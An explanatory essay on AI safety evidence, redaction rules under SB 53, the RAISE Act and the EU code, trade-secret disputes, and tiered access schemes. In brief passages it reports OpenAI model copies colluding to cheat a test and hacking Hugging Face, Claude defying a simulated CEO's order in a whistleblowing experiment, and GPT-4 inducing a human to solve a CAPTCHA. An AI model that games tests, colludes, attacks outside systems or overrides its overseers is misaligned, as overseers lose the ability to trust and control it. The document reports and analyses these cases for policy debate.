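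In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, argues against relying on conclusions alone. She reasons that nobody yet has settled methods for measuring whether people could lose control of advanced AI, so evaluators cannot simply check a company's claims against a standard, as an accountant might. Evaluators have to make difficult scientific judgements, and Cotra argues that outsiders should be able to read the evidence and reach their own.

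Cotra gives three reasons to publish the evidence. Rival companies need enough detail about each other's safety practices to copy them and learn whether they work. They get this detail mainly through publication, because sharing privately with a competitor is legally and socially hard. Scientists outside the companies could challenge the industry's assumptions, and they have less to gain from moving fast. Publication would also let people check the reviewers' work, which would make it harder for a developer to hire a reviewer who always agrees with it.

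The third reason applies equally to present harms. Suppose a vendor announces that an independent auditor found no bias in its hiring product. If the auditor publishes only that verdict, readers can't tell whether she tested 500 pairs of applicants or 24,000, or whether she tested the product itself or only the model inside it.

The first reason is harder to apply to the November assessment. Cotra wants companies to learn how their rivals train models to behave well and monitor them for misconduct, while Anthropic fears they will learn how to do research faster. An editor may be able to separate the two kinds of information in one document, but evidence about the speed of research could be hard to publish without revealing what makes it fast. Cotra accepts that perfect openness is impossible because companies will redact intellectual property and evaluators have limited time. In an earlier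 investigation, her team explained its methods but did not publish its prompts or code.

### What the laws let a developer remove

Contracts governed the cuts to METR's assessment, but three recent sets of rules cover redaction in the safety documents that developers must publish themselves. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which legislators amended to bring it closer to California's law, takes effect in January 2027. The European Union's AI Act has a voluntary code of practice that developers of general-purpose models can follow to show that they comply.

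| | What the developer may remove | What it must tell readers | What happens to the full text |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Whatever it must remove to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey another law | The character of the cut and the reason for it, as far as that reason allows | The developer keeps it for five years |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Much the same | Much the same | Much the same |
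| EU code of practice | Details that would weaken its safety or security measures, and sensitive commercial information | No explanation of individual cuts | The EU's AI Office receives it |

SB 53 lists trade secrets alongside public safety as grounds for redaction. It does not require weighing the public's interest in a passage against the developer's interest in hiding it. A developer that needs to remove a passage to protect a trade secret may therefore do so even if the passage is the strongest evidence that a model is dangerous. METR did consider that balance in its March review, so a voluntary reviewer applied a stricter test than the law.

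The duty to explain each redaction is more useful. A reader who sees "trade secret" beside a gap knows that the developer is not claiming a danger of misuse, and can challenge the redaction on that basis. But the developer has to explain only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction", and it decides that extent itself, so a single vague label might satisfy the law. White gave Byrne little more than such a label, though SB 53 did not apply to the document Byrne had requested.

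Keeping the full text for five years preserves the evidence in case an investigator later has the power to demand it. California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation. However, no official has to approve a redaction beforehand, and the developer does not have to routinely send the state an unredacted copy. The confidential summaries that large developers send to the Office of Emergency Services cover only catastrophic risks from internal use of their models.

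SB 53 also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. This should limit how far a developer can use redactions to leave a false impression, but someone who suspects that a published summary is misleading would often need the redacted passage to prove it.

New York's amended act adds an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers and publish yearly reports. An office with specialist staff might become better than a general prosecutor at spotting unjustified redactions, but this one has no record yet. The act also gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, while California normally gives them 15 days.

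The European approach depends more on regulators. Developers of the most capable models who sign the code give the AI Office their safety framework and model reports without redactions, and publish summaries where this is necessary to assess or reduce serious risks. Article 78 of the AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential information they receive. Regulators can therefore check whether a public summary is fair, but journalists cannot, and must rely on regulators to act on what they read.

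### Whether these laws cover present harms

SB 53 and the RAISE Act offer little help to anyone investigating discrimination, privacy violations or harm to workers. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime committed by a model without real human oversight, or a model escaping human control. A hiring model that wrongly rejects a million people falls outside this definition. New York's RAISE Act takes much the same approach.

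A developer can therefore comply with SB 53's rules on risk assessment without testing for bias. If it does test, it has no need to redact the results, because the law does not require it to publish them. The law requires a short report on each new model, including its intended uses and any general restrictions on them. An investigator could learn from this report whether the developer allows employers to screen applicants with the model, but not how well the model performs.

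The whistleblower protections have a similar gap. SB 53 protects employees responsible for handling the most serious safety incidents when they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act. An employee who found that her company had hidden evidence of racial bias would have to rely on California's general protections for people who report illegal conduct.

The EU's AI Act covers more, since Annex XI requires developers of general-purpose models to document, among other things, where their training data came from and any methods for detecting identifiable biases. This is close to what Gao and colleagues would have needed to explain why the hiring gap changed direction. But developers give this documentation to the AI Office and national authorities on request, and those officials must keep trade secrets confidential. The annex also does not require developers to document what data labellers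 earn.

The code's safety chapter lists four risks that developers must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers must also consider whether a model poses other large-scale risks, including risks to fundamental rights. Discrimination could qualify if it were widespread enough, but each developer initially decides whether it does.

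The AI Act deals with hiring more directly in its rules for high-risk systems. Companies that sell recruitment software will have to examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination and keep records for regulators. Employers will have to tell applicants when such a system helps make decisions about them, and a rejected applicant will often be entitled to an explanation of the system's role. These rules would give the applicant information that no report on catastrophic risk contains. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems, some to December 2027 and others to August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026). The recruitment rules will apply from December 2027.

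### Secrecy about the US government's own tests

The US government has begun testing the most capable models before the public can use them. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly does not require developers to get a license before release.

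The framework soon looked less voluntary. The export-control directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came that month, and OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that in early November officials were still refusing to disclose information about the framework. There can be good reasons to keep parts of such a framework secret, above all the detailed test questions about weapons.

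Those reasons do not apply to the list of subjects the government tests, the standard a model must meet, or the number of models the government has delayed. If officials published this information, outsiders could check whether the tests cover discrimination or privacy and whether the government holds one company to a stricter standard than another.

A Freedom of Information Act request for the results of the US government's tests of an AI model might fail, because the Act lets agencies withhold classified information and companies' trade secrets. The developer could still tell customers that the government had tested the model before release. An employer choosing hiring software might be reassured by this, but would have no way to find out whether anyone had tested the model for bias.

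## The charge that safety arguments protect commercial secrets

A developer that redacts a safety report often has both trade secrets and public safety to protect. Many critics suspect that companies talk about safety while mainly protecting their business. People who make this charge may mean any of three things, each of which needs different evidence:

- The safety reason is insincere. The company doesn't believe that publication would be dangerous, and only says so because it sounds better than wanting to stay ahead. To show this, a critic needs evidence of what people in the company thought, such as internal messages or testimony from former staff.
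- The safety reason is sincere but stretched. The company really fears helping an attacker, but uses that fear to cover facts that are valuable and harmless. A critic can show this without knowing anyone's thoughts, by finding harmless facts that the company withheld on safety grounds.
- The secrecy shields the company, whatever its motive. Here the critic needs evidence of effects, meaning who lost access to what, and what they would have found.

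*Algorithmic secrecy* can have that last effect even if everyone involved is honest. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026), a study of the international politics of AI, argues that companies present opacity as a necessary safeguard, but in practice it "functions as a competitive asset". The study's example is weaker than its argument, because it describes OpenAI as framing the limited release of GPT-4 as a safety imperative, when the company's report named both competition and safety.

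### What the critics say

Much of the best-known criticism goes beyond secrecy. Timnit Gebru, who co-wrote *Gender Shades* and runs the Distributed AI Research Institute, said in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026) that technology leaders were marketing their systems as "all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent". She called the result regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it. A month later she told Gil Duran, in *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)* (2026), that the industry's coded message was that AI would bring utopia if "the good guys" controlled it and an apocalypse otherwise. She linked this message to the stock market listings and defence contracts that OpenAI and Anthropic wanted.

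Supporters of open models make a similar accusation. In November 2025 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote that people who wanted regulatory capture were using "dubious studies" to get open models regulated out of existence.

These claims are about why companies warn of disaster and what laws they want. A company could publish all its training data or hide everything, whether it believes its warnings or exaggerates them to impress investors. So evidence that talk of extinction is good marketing doesn't show that any particular redaction is unjustified.

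In Satyanarayana's interview *Timnit Gebru* (June 2026), Gebru called AI research "corporate-driven and sloppy" and said researchers were neglecting basic practices such as transparency and proper documentation. She blamed corporate and military incentives, and did not say that anyone was using safety as an excuse for secrecy. In March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and two colleagues issued a statement. They dismissed fears of powerful digital minds and asked for "regulation that enforces transparency", including a duty to disclose training data and model designs.

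Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, says in *Open Source* (Whittaker, 2026), "I think openness should be the floor." Signal publishes its code so that outside experts can look for faults in it, and she says Signal doesn't want people to trust it because "Meredith is a good talker". Her argument applies equally to honest and dishonest companies, since outsiders cannot tell them apart without something to inspect.

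Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute makes the charge of insincerity most directly. The institute records that in April 2026 she called Mythos "a strategic announcement to show that they're open for business", and that *The Guardian* later quoted her calling it "a marketing post". In the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, she says that Anthropic is dropping the "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself, and that its policies had always focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on harm from existing chatbots.

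Khlaaf was right that outsiders could not check Anthropic's claims in April. But Epoch AI later found that Mythos was unusually good at exploiting software flaws, so the announcement was not empty marketing, even if it was also good publicity.

Other critics suspect that companies keep secrets to avoid lawsuits. Schmidt (2023), in *Calling it shut on OpenAI*, doubted that competition and safety were the only reasons for the secrecy about GPT-4, because hiding the training data also makes it harder for people to sue over the use of their work. Andres Guadamuz, who studies intellectual property law at the University of Sussex, agreed that the secrecy might be a legal defence. He called it "safety through obscurity" and told Fast Company Middle East that "openness makes you vulnerable".

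An interviewer put this suspicion to OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever. He answered that "training data is technology" and that OpenAI withheld it for much the same reason it withheld the number of parameters, according to a passage reproduced by the education researcher Stephen Downes. Sutskever had named competition as the main reason for the company's secrecy, so he was in effect saying that it kept the data secret mostly for profit. He did not say whether lawsuits were also a reason.

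Companies can also use ignorance as an excuse for withholding information. According to *When the black box problem becomes the default message*, the sociologist Alondra Nelson argued in a 2026 talk that the industry conflates what nobody can know about a model with what companies know but withhold. Nobody fully understands how a large model reaches its answers, but a developer can still know whom it paid to label the data.

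### Safety advocates who oppose secrecy

Many people who worry about catastrophe join those who worry about discrimination in attacking the companies for telling the public too little, even though we might expect the first group to want secrecy.

Sneha Revanur, who founded the youth group Encode Justice and describes herself as an advocate for safer AI, mentions both discrimination and the possibility that AI could advise a terrorist on a biological weapon in *We Must Put an End to AI’s Culture of Secrecy* (2024). She describes how OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company and never to reveal that promise. Those who refused risked losing their shares. Sam Altman said the company was removing these terms. Such a contract could silence someone who knew of a catastrophic danger as easily as someone who knew of biased test results, so it is hard to defend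 as a safety measure.

The newsletter Transformer gets most of its money from a large funder of AI safety work. Its 2025 article *We need to know what's happening with AI* complained that AI companies were becoming less open just as they warned that their models might soon help people make biological weapons. It called on them to publish test results, forecasts and plans in enough detail for outsiders to check. Peter Wildeford, who co-founded the policy institute IAPS, told the newsletter that the companies "do the homework and grade the homework".

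An incident at OpenAI in 2026 drew similar complaints. Jackson and Ford (2026) report in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* that about 1,200 copies of OpenAI's models collaborated on a message board to cheat in a test, and about 700 of them attacked the company Hugging Face to get the answers. Jackson and Ford called the limits on the outside investigation "terrifying". In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Mowshowitz (2026) objected that OpenAI's own account, unlike the outside investigators' account, quoted almost none of the models' reasoning. He called OpenAI's account "not the full report we need".

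Someone who fears a catastrophe and someone who fears a biased hiring system may both want a developer to publish its test results, but still disagree about whether the public should be able to download its most capable model.

### Does secrecy follow danger or money?

We can test the charge by comparing what companies keep secret with what they publish. A company motivated by safety would guard the most dangerous facts most closely and publish harmless ones, while a company motivated by money would guard whatever has commercial value or could help someone sue it. Either motive would lead a company to keep the weights of its best models secret, so that secrecy is no evidence for either, and we need to look at cases where the two motives would lead to different choices.

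| Information or decision | If danger decides | If money decides | What companies did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of the most capable models | Secret | Secret | Mostly secret |
| Labellers' pay | Public | Secret if embarrassing or useful to rivals | Only Stability AI gave a figure in 2024 |
| Sources of the training data | Public in outline | Secret | Mostly secret |
| General account of how a company protects its weights | Public | Little reason to hide it | Anthropic and Google gave one |
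| Release of a model that is unusually good at hacking | Delayed | Sold quickly, unless delay is good publicity | Anthropic delayed Mythos |

The rows on pay and training data fit the commercial explanation much better. For the 2025 Transparency Index, for example, researchers asked OpenAI for the five largest sources of text it had licensed and how it had paid them. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* records "Not disclosed" for both, with no further information. A company could earn the point on payment just by saying that its contracts forbade it to give details. A list of publishers who sold their archives would be of little use to a terrorist, but it might interest a rival negotiating with the same publishers, or a writer whose publisher had licensed her work without asking her.

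The Mythos case is evidence against this charge. If Anthropic had cared only about revenue, it would probably have sold the model at once. Khlaaf argues that the announcement was worth more as publicity than immediate sales would have been, which is hard to rule out. But that explanation fits the company's later conduct less well. Anthropic blocked most biology questions on Fable 5, including harmless ones about symptoms, which annoyed paying customers and brought little publicity.

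The best private evidence about motive is an email Sutskever sent to Elon Musk in 2016. *OpenAI's Latest Threats Make a Mockery of Its Claims to Openness*, by the Center for AI Policy, a safety advocacy group, quotes his statement that as AI came closer "it will make sense to start being less open", and presents it as a retreat from OpenAI's founding promise. But OpenAI published more of the email in 2024, and in it Sutskever worried that someone unscrupulous with enough computers could use shared research to build an unsafe AI. He also wrote that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being, because it helped with recruitment. Because he privately gave safety as a reason for secrecy, and the business reason he gave favored openness, the email counts against the charge of insincerity, though only for one person in 2016. By 2023 he was telling the public that competition was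 the main reason for secrecy.

The test treats each omission as a decision, but some facts may be missing because nobody at the company thought of publishing them. A company may also withhold one document out of fear of misuse and another for profit, so the result for one fact doesn't transfer to another. Overall, the record modestly supports the charge that companies stretch safety reasons. It much more strongly supports the simpler claim that they keep a lot secret for profit, and often admit it or give no reason.

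### If companies gave up every safety reason

If every developer stopped citing safety but kept its other reasons for secrecy, most of what an investigator of present harms needs would stay hidden. The risk of catastrophic misuse never justified withholding labellers' pay, the results of bias tests or the number of employers using a model. Companies would still keep their weights and training methods secret because these are valuable, and many would still hide their data sources from rivals and lawyers.

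Without the argument from catastrophic misuse, outsiders would have had the full GPT-2 nine months sooner and a Mythos-class model about two months sooner, and biologists and patients would get fewer wrongful refusals. Companies might also publish the weapons questions they use to test models and exactly what triggers their safeguards, which would help attackers more than people looking for bias.

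Companies' own stated reasons fit this estimate. Anthropic, for example, mostly cited intellectual property for the Transparency Index and the cuts that METR checked in March. Companies don't need a safety reason to keep such things secret, because the law already protects trade secrets.

Software companies relied on trade secret law long before anyone worried that chatbots might help with weapons. *Hiring Fairly in the Age of Algorithms* (2020) describes how they used it to keep information from consumers and civil rights groups. It predicts that vendors of hiring software would use the Defend Trade Secrets Act, a 2016 federal law, "as a shield to scrutiny" from the Justice Department and the public. It does not name biological weapons or cyberattacks as part of the problem.

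If companies could instead cite only safety, and no commercial or legal reasons, they could still withhold the weights of their most capable models, parts of the training data and the details of safeguards. Nearly everything else on the list would become public, except records that would expose users or applicants. Bommasani and colleagues point out that companies already produce much of this information for internal use, so they would often lose little but secrecy by publishing it.

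Safety arguments are therefore less to blame than the charge suggests for outsiders' inability to find present harms. They might still do indirect damage by making lawmakers and journalists more willing to accept secrecy in general, but nobody seems to have measured this effect.

### Mixed motives and unflattering findings

Companies can reply to the charge of insincerity that a reason for secrecy can be both profitable and true. A pharmacist who locks up morphine protects both her stock and the public. If a fact would help someone make a pathogen, it is dangerous no matter how much its owner profits from hiding it.

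This reply works when outsiders can assess the danger themselves, but if they have to rely on the company's account, its financial interest is a good reason to trust that account less. Anthropic's Dario Amodei seems to accept that the public has little trust in the industry. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, he attributes the public's negative view of AI to "a crisis of trust" in companies, governments and the technology industry, not mainly to warnings about risk.

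The reply also doesn't justify withholding facts that aren't dangerous. A company that withholds those has to defend commercial secrecy openly, and there is a reasonable defence. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (2020) argues that trade secrets encourage competition, and that forcing companies to reveal their methods could hurt small firms more than large ones. It still expects authorities to demand source code and other relevant information when the stakes are high, for example after an accident. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) notes that computer security companies long made the same objection to transparency, but their industry became more open anyway and does not appear to have been seriously harmed.

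Defenders also point out that some companies publish findings that make them look bad. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) reported on an Anthropic experiment in which Claude discovered that a new model appeared to have failed a safety test. A simulated Amodei told Claude to stop raising the alarm, but Claude continued and helped an employee blow the whistle. The lead researcher said the findings exposed serious gaps in control and accountability. However, the Bureau also noted that researchers construct such scenarios deliberately, which raises questions about the company's incentives.

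A frightening result can also advertise a model by suggesting that it is powerful. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) suggests that stories about such results may be "the best advertising money can’t buy". Its example is a famous story from OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, in which the model got a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA. Companies publish system cards voluntarily, and this one left out the experimenters' prompts and interventions.

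When a company publishes embarrassing results about its own model, mundane ones are better evidence of candour than frightening ones. Anthropic could hardly have expected to attract customers by publishing Mythos Preview's disappointing results on social stereotypes.

### When a faster rival counts as a danger

A reply that is harder to answer is that faster rivals are themselves a safety problem. If companies are already developing AI faster than anyone can learn to control it, even a method unrelated to weapons could bring a catastrophe closer by speeding up a competitor.

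*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) makes a related argument about "algorithmic secrets", techniques that let a developer train a powerful model with fewer resources or give it new abilities. It observes that these increasingly remain unpublished "due to commercial interests", and argues that governments and developers may also need to restrict them to prevent misuse. On this view, a company that keeps a method secret for profit may also be helping to prevent misuse.

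The safety argument for secrecy is plausible for some methods. A technique that cut the cost of training tenfold would put powerful models within reach of many more groups, and nobody could undo its release. But trade secrets are valuable largely because competitors don't have them, so if anything that helps a competitor counts as dangerous, a company can justify keeping nearly all of its trade secrets on safety grounds.

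The argument could then cover facts unrelated to a model's abilities. A company might refuse to name its labelling contractor because a rival could hire the same people, or to publish their wages because a rival could offer more. It could hide its data suppliers for the same reason. Each disclosure might speed up a competitor slightly, but outsiders need this information to find present harms.

To justify withholding a particular fact in this way, a company has to show several things:

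- The fact would save a rival a significant amount of time. A new training method might. A labeller's hourly wage almost certainly wouldn't.
- The rival's progress would add to the danger. If a follower only catches up, the most capable model in the world is no more capable than before. The danger grows if the follower is less careful, if more groups now have dangerous models, or if the leader starts to hurry.
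- The leader will use its advantage for safety. Being several months ahead protects the public only if the company spends some of that time on testing, repairs or delay.
- The person asking would pass the fact to a rival or use it to compete. Hardly any regulator or rejected job applicant would.

Anthropic can say that it has used its lead for safety at least once, when it held back Mythos so that defenders could fix their software. Its record on speed fits the argument less well. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critical post on a forum popular with safety advocates, says that Anthropic's leaders repeatedly gave staff and early investors the impression that the company would not push AI abilities forward. Anthropic later released models that it described as advancing those abilities.

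When Anthropic withheld much of METR's evidence about its pace of development, it said the material was commercially sensitive and could help rivals speed up. It did not say whether it thought faster rivals would endanger the public or only its business. If it meant the public, it has to explain why rivals' speed is more dangerous than its own. Perhaps Anthropic is more careful, but outsiders would need evidence to believe that, and this argument gives the company a reason to withhold that evidence.

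### Openness can serve business too

Some critics of secrecy have commercial interests too. On 24 July 2026 Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other companies and organisations published a letter calling for wider use of models whose weights anyone can download. *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* (Scott, 2026) reports that more than 270 had signed by 3 August, including investment firms and defence companies. Nvidia sells the chips that run such models, whoever makes them.

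Google and OpenAI also signed, although they keep their best models closed. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that this left Anthropic alone in defending a business model that all three still depended on. Amodei replied that Anthropic had never called for a ban on open models, and described less capable ones as "a public good". He still wanted tighter controls on what could make powerful models dangerous, including sales of advanced chips to authoritarian governments.

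Four days after the open-weights letter, employees of leading AI companies published another letter, asking the US government to support an international effort to slow the most advanced AI development. Scott thinks both letters would strengthen large companies, the first by spreading their products through the economy and the second by making a few developers indispensable to defining the dangers and writing the rules.

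David Gray Widder, Whittaker and Sarah Myers West had made the underlying argument in *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, published in *Nature* in 2024. They accept that people can inspect, reuse and build on an open model. But they argue that training a large model from scratch still takes data, labour and computing power that few organisations can afford, so openness alone does not make the industry less concentrated. They also observe that powerful companies use claims about openness to shape policy, some saying that open AI helps democracy and innovation and others that it threatens safety.

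In her 2026 interview, Whittaker calls borrowing the prestige of open-source software "narrative arbitrage". She says downloadable weights can be useful, for instance to an organisation that must keep its data on its own computers. People can't learn from the weights how the developer got its data.

The defence from mixed motives applies here too. Nvidia's profits don't make an open model less useful to a clinic, and Anthropic's profits don't make a pathogen less dangerous. Both sides have money at stake, so comparing their motives does little to settle the dispute.

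### Trade secrets in the courtroom

Courts have dealt with companies' secrecy claims for years without first deciding whether the company was sincere. In *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* (2018), the legal scholar Rebecca Wexler examined how courts handled these claims for software that police, prosecutors and parole boards use against people accused or convicted of crimes.

One of her cases concerned Martell Chubbs, whom California charged with a murder committed in 1977. Part of the evidence came from TrueAllele, a program that estimates how likely a mixed DNA sample is to include a particular person's DNA. The trial judge ordered its maker to show the defence the source code. In 2015 an appeal court reversed that order because Chubbs had not shown that he needed the code. That requirement is difficult to meet, since a defendant may have to see the code to explain what is wrong with it.

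Wexler calls this kind of trade secret privilege "harmful, ahistorical, and unnecessary". Trade secret law exists to stop competitors from taking a company's methods, and a man on trial for murder is not competing with the maker of DNA software. She argues that judges should treat such secrets in criminal cases much as they do in civil ones, by letting the other side's lawyers and experts see the material under an order not to reveal it. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) quotes her view that the privilege "overprotects intellectual property". *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a law article, similarly calls it "somewhat ironic" that criminal courts protect the secrecy of code so much more than civil courts do.

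Companies have sometimes refused even confidential inspection. The same article describes how Diebold, a voting machine maker, refused in 2005 to follow a North Carolina law requiring it to place its source code with an approved agent, which was not a competitor and would not have published the code. According to *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, public bodies also sometimes try to avoid oversight by claiming secrecy for tools they built themselves.

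In 2016 a federal judge ordered New York City's crime laboratory to give a defendant's expert the code for a DNA program the laboratory had built. The expert found that the program dropped some data from its calculations in a way that users might not notice. The laboratory stood by its results. In 2017 the judge lifted the confidentiality order at ProPublica's request, and the newsroom published the code. Not all courts have followed the *Chubbs* decision. In 2021 a New Jersey appeal court ordered the maker of TrueAllele to let a defendant's experts examine its code under a confidentiality order.

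A lawsuit by teachers in Houston suggests that another response to a secret algorithm is to stop using it, rather than force its disclosure. The school district used scores from a private company's software to decide which teachers to dismiss, and the company would not reveal enough for the teachers to check their scores. In 2017 a federal judge let their claim of unfair procedure go to trial. He thought the company could keep its trade secrets, but that the district might have to stop basing dismissals on an algorithm nobody could check. The claim rested on a constitutional duty that binds public employers, so an applicant rejected by a private company's software could not make the same claim.

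## Tiered and vetted access

Tiered and vetted access means that the holder of secret material lets particular people see particular parts on agreed terms, instead of publishing it or hiding it from everyone. A civil court can do something similar by letting one side's experts read the other side's trade secrets on condition that they tell nobody else. How much such access helps people investigating present harms depends on the details, especially who may apply and who decides.

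### Using a model without holding it

Shevlane (2022) observes in *Structured Access* that a trained model is both information and a tool. Anyone with the weights can copy and alter the model, but someone who only sends it questions over the internet can use it without being able to do either. A developer that keeps the weights on its own computers can therefore decide who uses the model and for what, watch for violations, and withdraw an ability that turns out to be dangerous.

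Shevlane thinks this works better than publishing a model with parts missing. In 2019 Microsoft researchers released a chatbot called DialoGPT without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because its answers were often offensive. Users either couldn't generate any text or found substitute code online and could use the model without restriction, so leaving out the code could not block harmful uses while allowing harmless ones.

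Structured access can also serve research. Shevlane suggests that an outsider could write a program to examine a model's internal workings and send it to the developer, who would run it and return only the results. Without holding the weights, an auditor could then look for signs that a hiring model infers applicants' ages. But she would have to trust that the developer had run her program on the model employers use.

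Critics object that this leaves developers in control of who studies their products. Shevlane replies that governments could set the rules, or a central organisation could host many developers' models and decide who gets access to each. He adds that spreading a technology does not always spread power. People who download a model can use it but have no say in how others use it, and an employee, for example, can't run workplace surveillance software on her boss. This is a good answer to people who want every model to be downloadable, but it does not help a researcher whom a developer turns away before those rules or that organisation exist.

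*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) lists six levels of access to AI systems: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, cloud-based or API access (which lets other software use the model), downloadable, and fully open. Structured access falls in the middle of this range. The levels describe how people can reach a system, and knowing a system's level reveals little about what else its developer discloses. People can download both IBM's Granite and Meta's Llama 4, but IBM disclosed far more about how it built its model.

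### Deeper access for outside evaluators

Evaluators who test a model at a developer's invitation often get little more than an ordinary customer does. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish access to the model from information about it and from time to test it. They propose three levels:

- **AL1.** The evaluator has black-box access and minimal information about the model. This might suit a minor update.
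- **AL2.** She also sees some internal signals, such as the probability the model gives each possible next word, and gets substantial information. This might suit a large jump in ability.
- **AL3.** She has white-box access and comprehensive information. This might suit a case where the decision to release depends on her results.

Evaluators need time to design tests for a particular model, find the mistakes in those tests and run them again. Two outside organisations had access to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 for less than a week in 2025.

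Charnock and colleagues designed these levels for tests of dangerous abilities, but an auditor of hiring software could use them too, since the probabilities available at AL2 would make a small sample more informative. Deeper access also puts developers' secrets at risk. An evaluator can sometimes work out a model's size from those probabilities, and one who works with several developers may unintentionally carry know-how between them.

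The deepest form of access is an embedded assessment, in which evaluators work in the developer's offices with access like an employee's. METR tried this at Anthropic in March 2026. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends that evaluators and developers agree in advance on access, security, independence and legal protection. The evaluators could then ask for anything else they needed, and the developer would have to give a reason for refusing. They would publish a detailed report at least every three months. The developer could redact sensitive facts but not findings that were merely unfavourable, and the evaluators would tell readers whether a redaction affected their conclusions. Serious concerns would go to a senior employee, then to the board or another oversight body, and eventually to a government.

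This plan would give the public much more than most current arrangements do, but the developer chooses which evaluators to invite, and those it doesn't invite have nobody to appeal to.

### Data that researchers can query but not copy

Some archives let researchers analyse records without taking them away. SOMAR, the University of Michigan's social media archive, holds datasets that are highly sensitive or could identify people. According to SOMAR's *Data Access Application Guide*, researchers can use these only inside a secure virtual environment. Lawyers in American patent cases read source code in a similar way, on a secured computer at the opposing lawyers' offices, with every visit logged and no copies allowed.

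A facility of this kind would suit training data. A researcher could search the data for passports and medical records and publish the number found without taking any documents out of the facility.

Staff have to check the results as well as the data, because results that are harmless individually can reveal a secret when combined. Suppose a researcher learns that 100 job applicants have an average score of 60, and that the average without one particular applicant is 59.8. The scores add up to 6,000 with her and 5,920.2 without her, so her score is 79.8. Facilities can prevent this by refusing to release results about groups that differ by only a few people, or by adding small random errors to the results.

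Some versions of these facilities use hardware or encryption to stop each side from seeing what the other wants to keep private. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues expect that these versions will have to become more efficient before developers can rely on them for very large models.

### The disguised toxins

Companies that make DNA to order screen for dangerous requests, mostly by comparing each order with known sequences. In 2023 Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft found that free AI tools could get round this check by redesigning a toxic protein so that its sequence looked unfamiliar but its predicted shape, and so perhaps its effect, stayed much the same. Thousands of redesigned versions of the poison ricin got past the software at two large DNA companies.

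In a Microsoft Research podcast, the team says it then told the companies and a few government contacts, and the main screening programs had a fix within about two weeks. The team next widened the test to 72 proteins, 62 of them toxins and 10 from viruses. Wittmann says the first paper took a month to write and a month or two to expand, but deciding what to publish took a year and a half to nearly two years. Some advisers thought nobody could build defences without the details, while others thought such details should never be released.

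The team left the sensitive material out of the manuscript it sent to *Science*, and the journal's reviewers asked the team to restore some of it. The compromise was a permanent system of vetted access run by IBBIS, a non-profit biosecurity organisation in Geneva. *Science* accepted this arrangement and published the paper, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, in October 2025.

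To decide what to restrict, the team asked what a person with bad intentions could do with each item that he could not already do with free tools. This test of marginal risk allowed them to publish much that they had left out of an earlier draft. They sorted the rest into three tiers:

- The redesigned sequences. Someone could produce similar ones himself, but a ready-made collection would save him the trouble.
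- The sequences together with a record of which ones the screening software had caught. An attacker would learn which to try.
- The code for the whole process, which would let him redesign other proteins.

An applicant needs an affiliation with a recognisable institution, or a good explanation for not having one, and a reason for wanting the material. IBBIS reviews the request. According to Microsoft's announcement of the scheme, successful applicants sign an agreement that includes non-disclosure terms. Rejected applicants receive a list of reasons and can respond to it. Tessa Alexanian of IBBIS says the aim was to decide what should keep people out and to let most others in.

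The plan to share the bird flu papers selectively failed in 2012 because nobody could settle who would run it or what the criteria would be. Microsoft and IBBIS settled both before publication. The same team's July 2026 follow-up, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues' *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, again directs requests for the restricted data to IBBIS.

The scheme still has two weaknesses. First, Alexanian is an author of both papers, so the organisation that guards the data is not fully independent of the people who restricted it. Second, rejected applicants appeal to the same organisation that rejected them.

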